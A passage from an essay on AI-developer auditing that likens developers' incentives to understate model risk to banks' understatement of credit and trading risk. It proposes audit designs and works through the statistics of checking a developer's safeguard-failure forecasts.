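Developers have at least as strong an incentive to understate risk as the banks did. A bank that reported a loan honestly had to hold perhaps 15% more capital for it. A developer that finds its model has crossed a threshold may have to delay a launch or add expensive safeguards, and a competitor may release a similar model first. Developers also have more discretion, because they can choose what "low" means, whereas the banks had to estimate the probability of a defined event, a default within twelve months.

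AI developers' record is too short to show a pattern like the banks'. METR concluded in November that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating, which is consistent with the bank studies. But in the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which is evidence against such a pattern.

Auditors could start building a better record by copying the researchers' designs. To repeat the German comparison, an auditor could have a developer's evaluation team estimate how often outside testers will get past the safeguards on two models, one awaiting release and one the developer has already withdrawn. If the team is consistently more optimistic about the model awaiting release, and the outside tests do not support the difference, the launch is probably affecting its judgement. To repeat the American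 comparison, the auditor could have several teams estimate the risk from one model without seeing each other's answers. Staff from a rival developer should not be the only other team, since they could have the same reasons for optimism, or a reason to make a competitor look dangerous.

The study of trading desks found that banks understated their risk most when they were short of capital. AI developers might similarly understate risk most in the weeks after a rival's launch or the months before they raise money. An auditor who visits on a fixed date each year could miss both periods.

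An auditor would need a long time to reach a firm conclusion this way, because a developer makes far fewer forecasts than a trading desk. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and makes 20 forecasts for each, all giving a 5% chance of some failure, such as outside testers getting past a particular filter within a week. If the forecasts are accurate, about 4 of the 80 failures should happen. An auditor who flags any developer with 8 or more failures will wrongly flag an accurate one about 5% of the time, but will catch one whose true failure rate is 10%, twice what it claims, only about 55% of the time. These figures also assume that the 80 results are independent, which they would not be if one technique defeated several filters at once.
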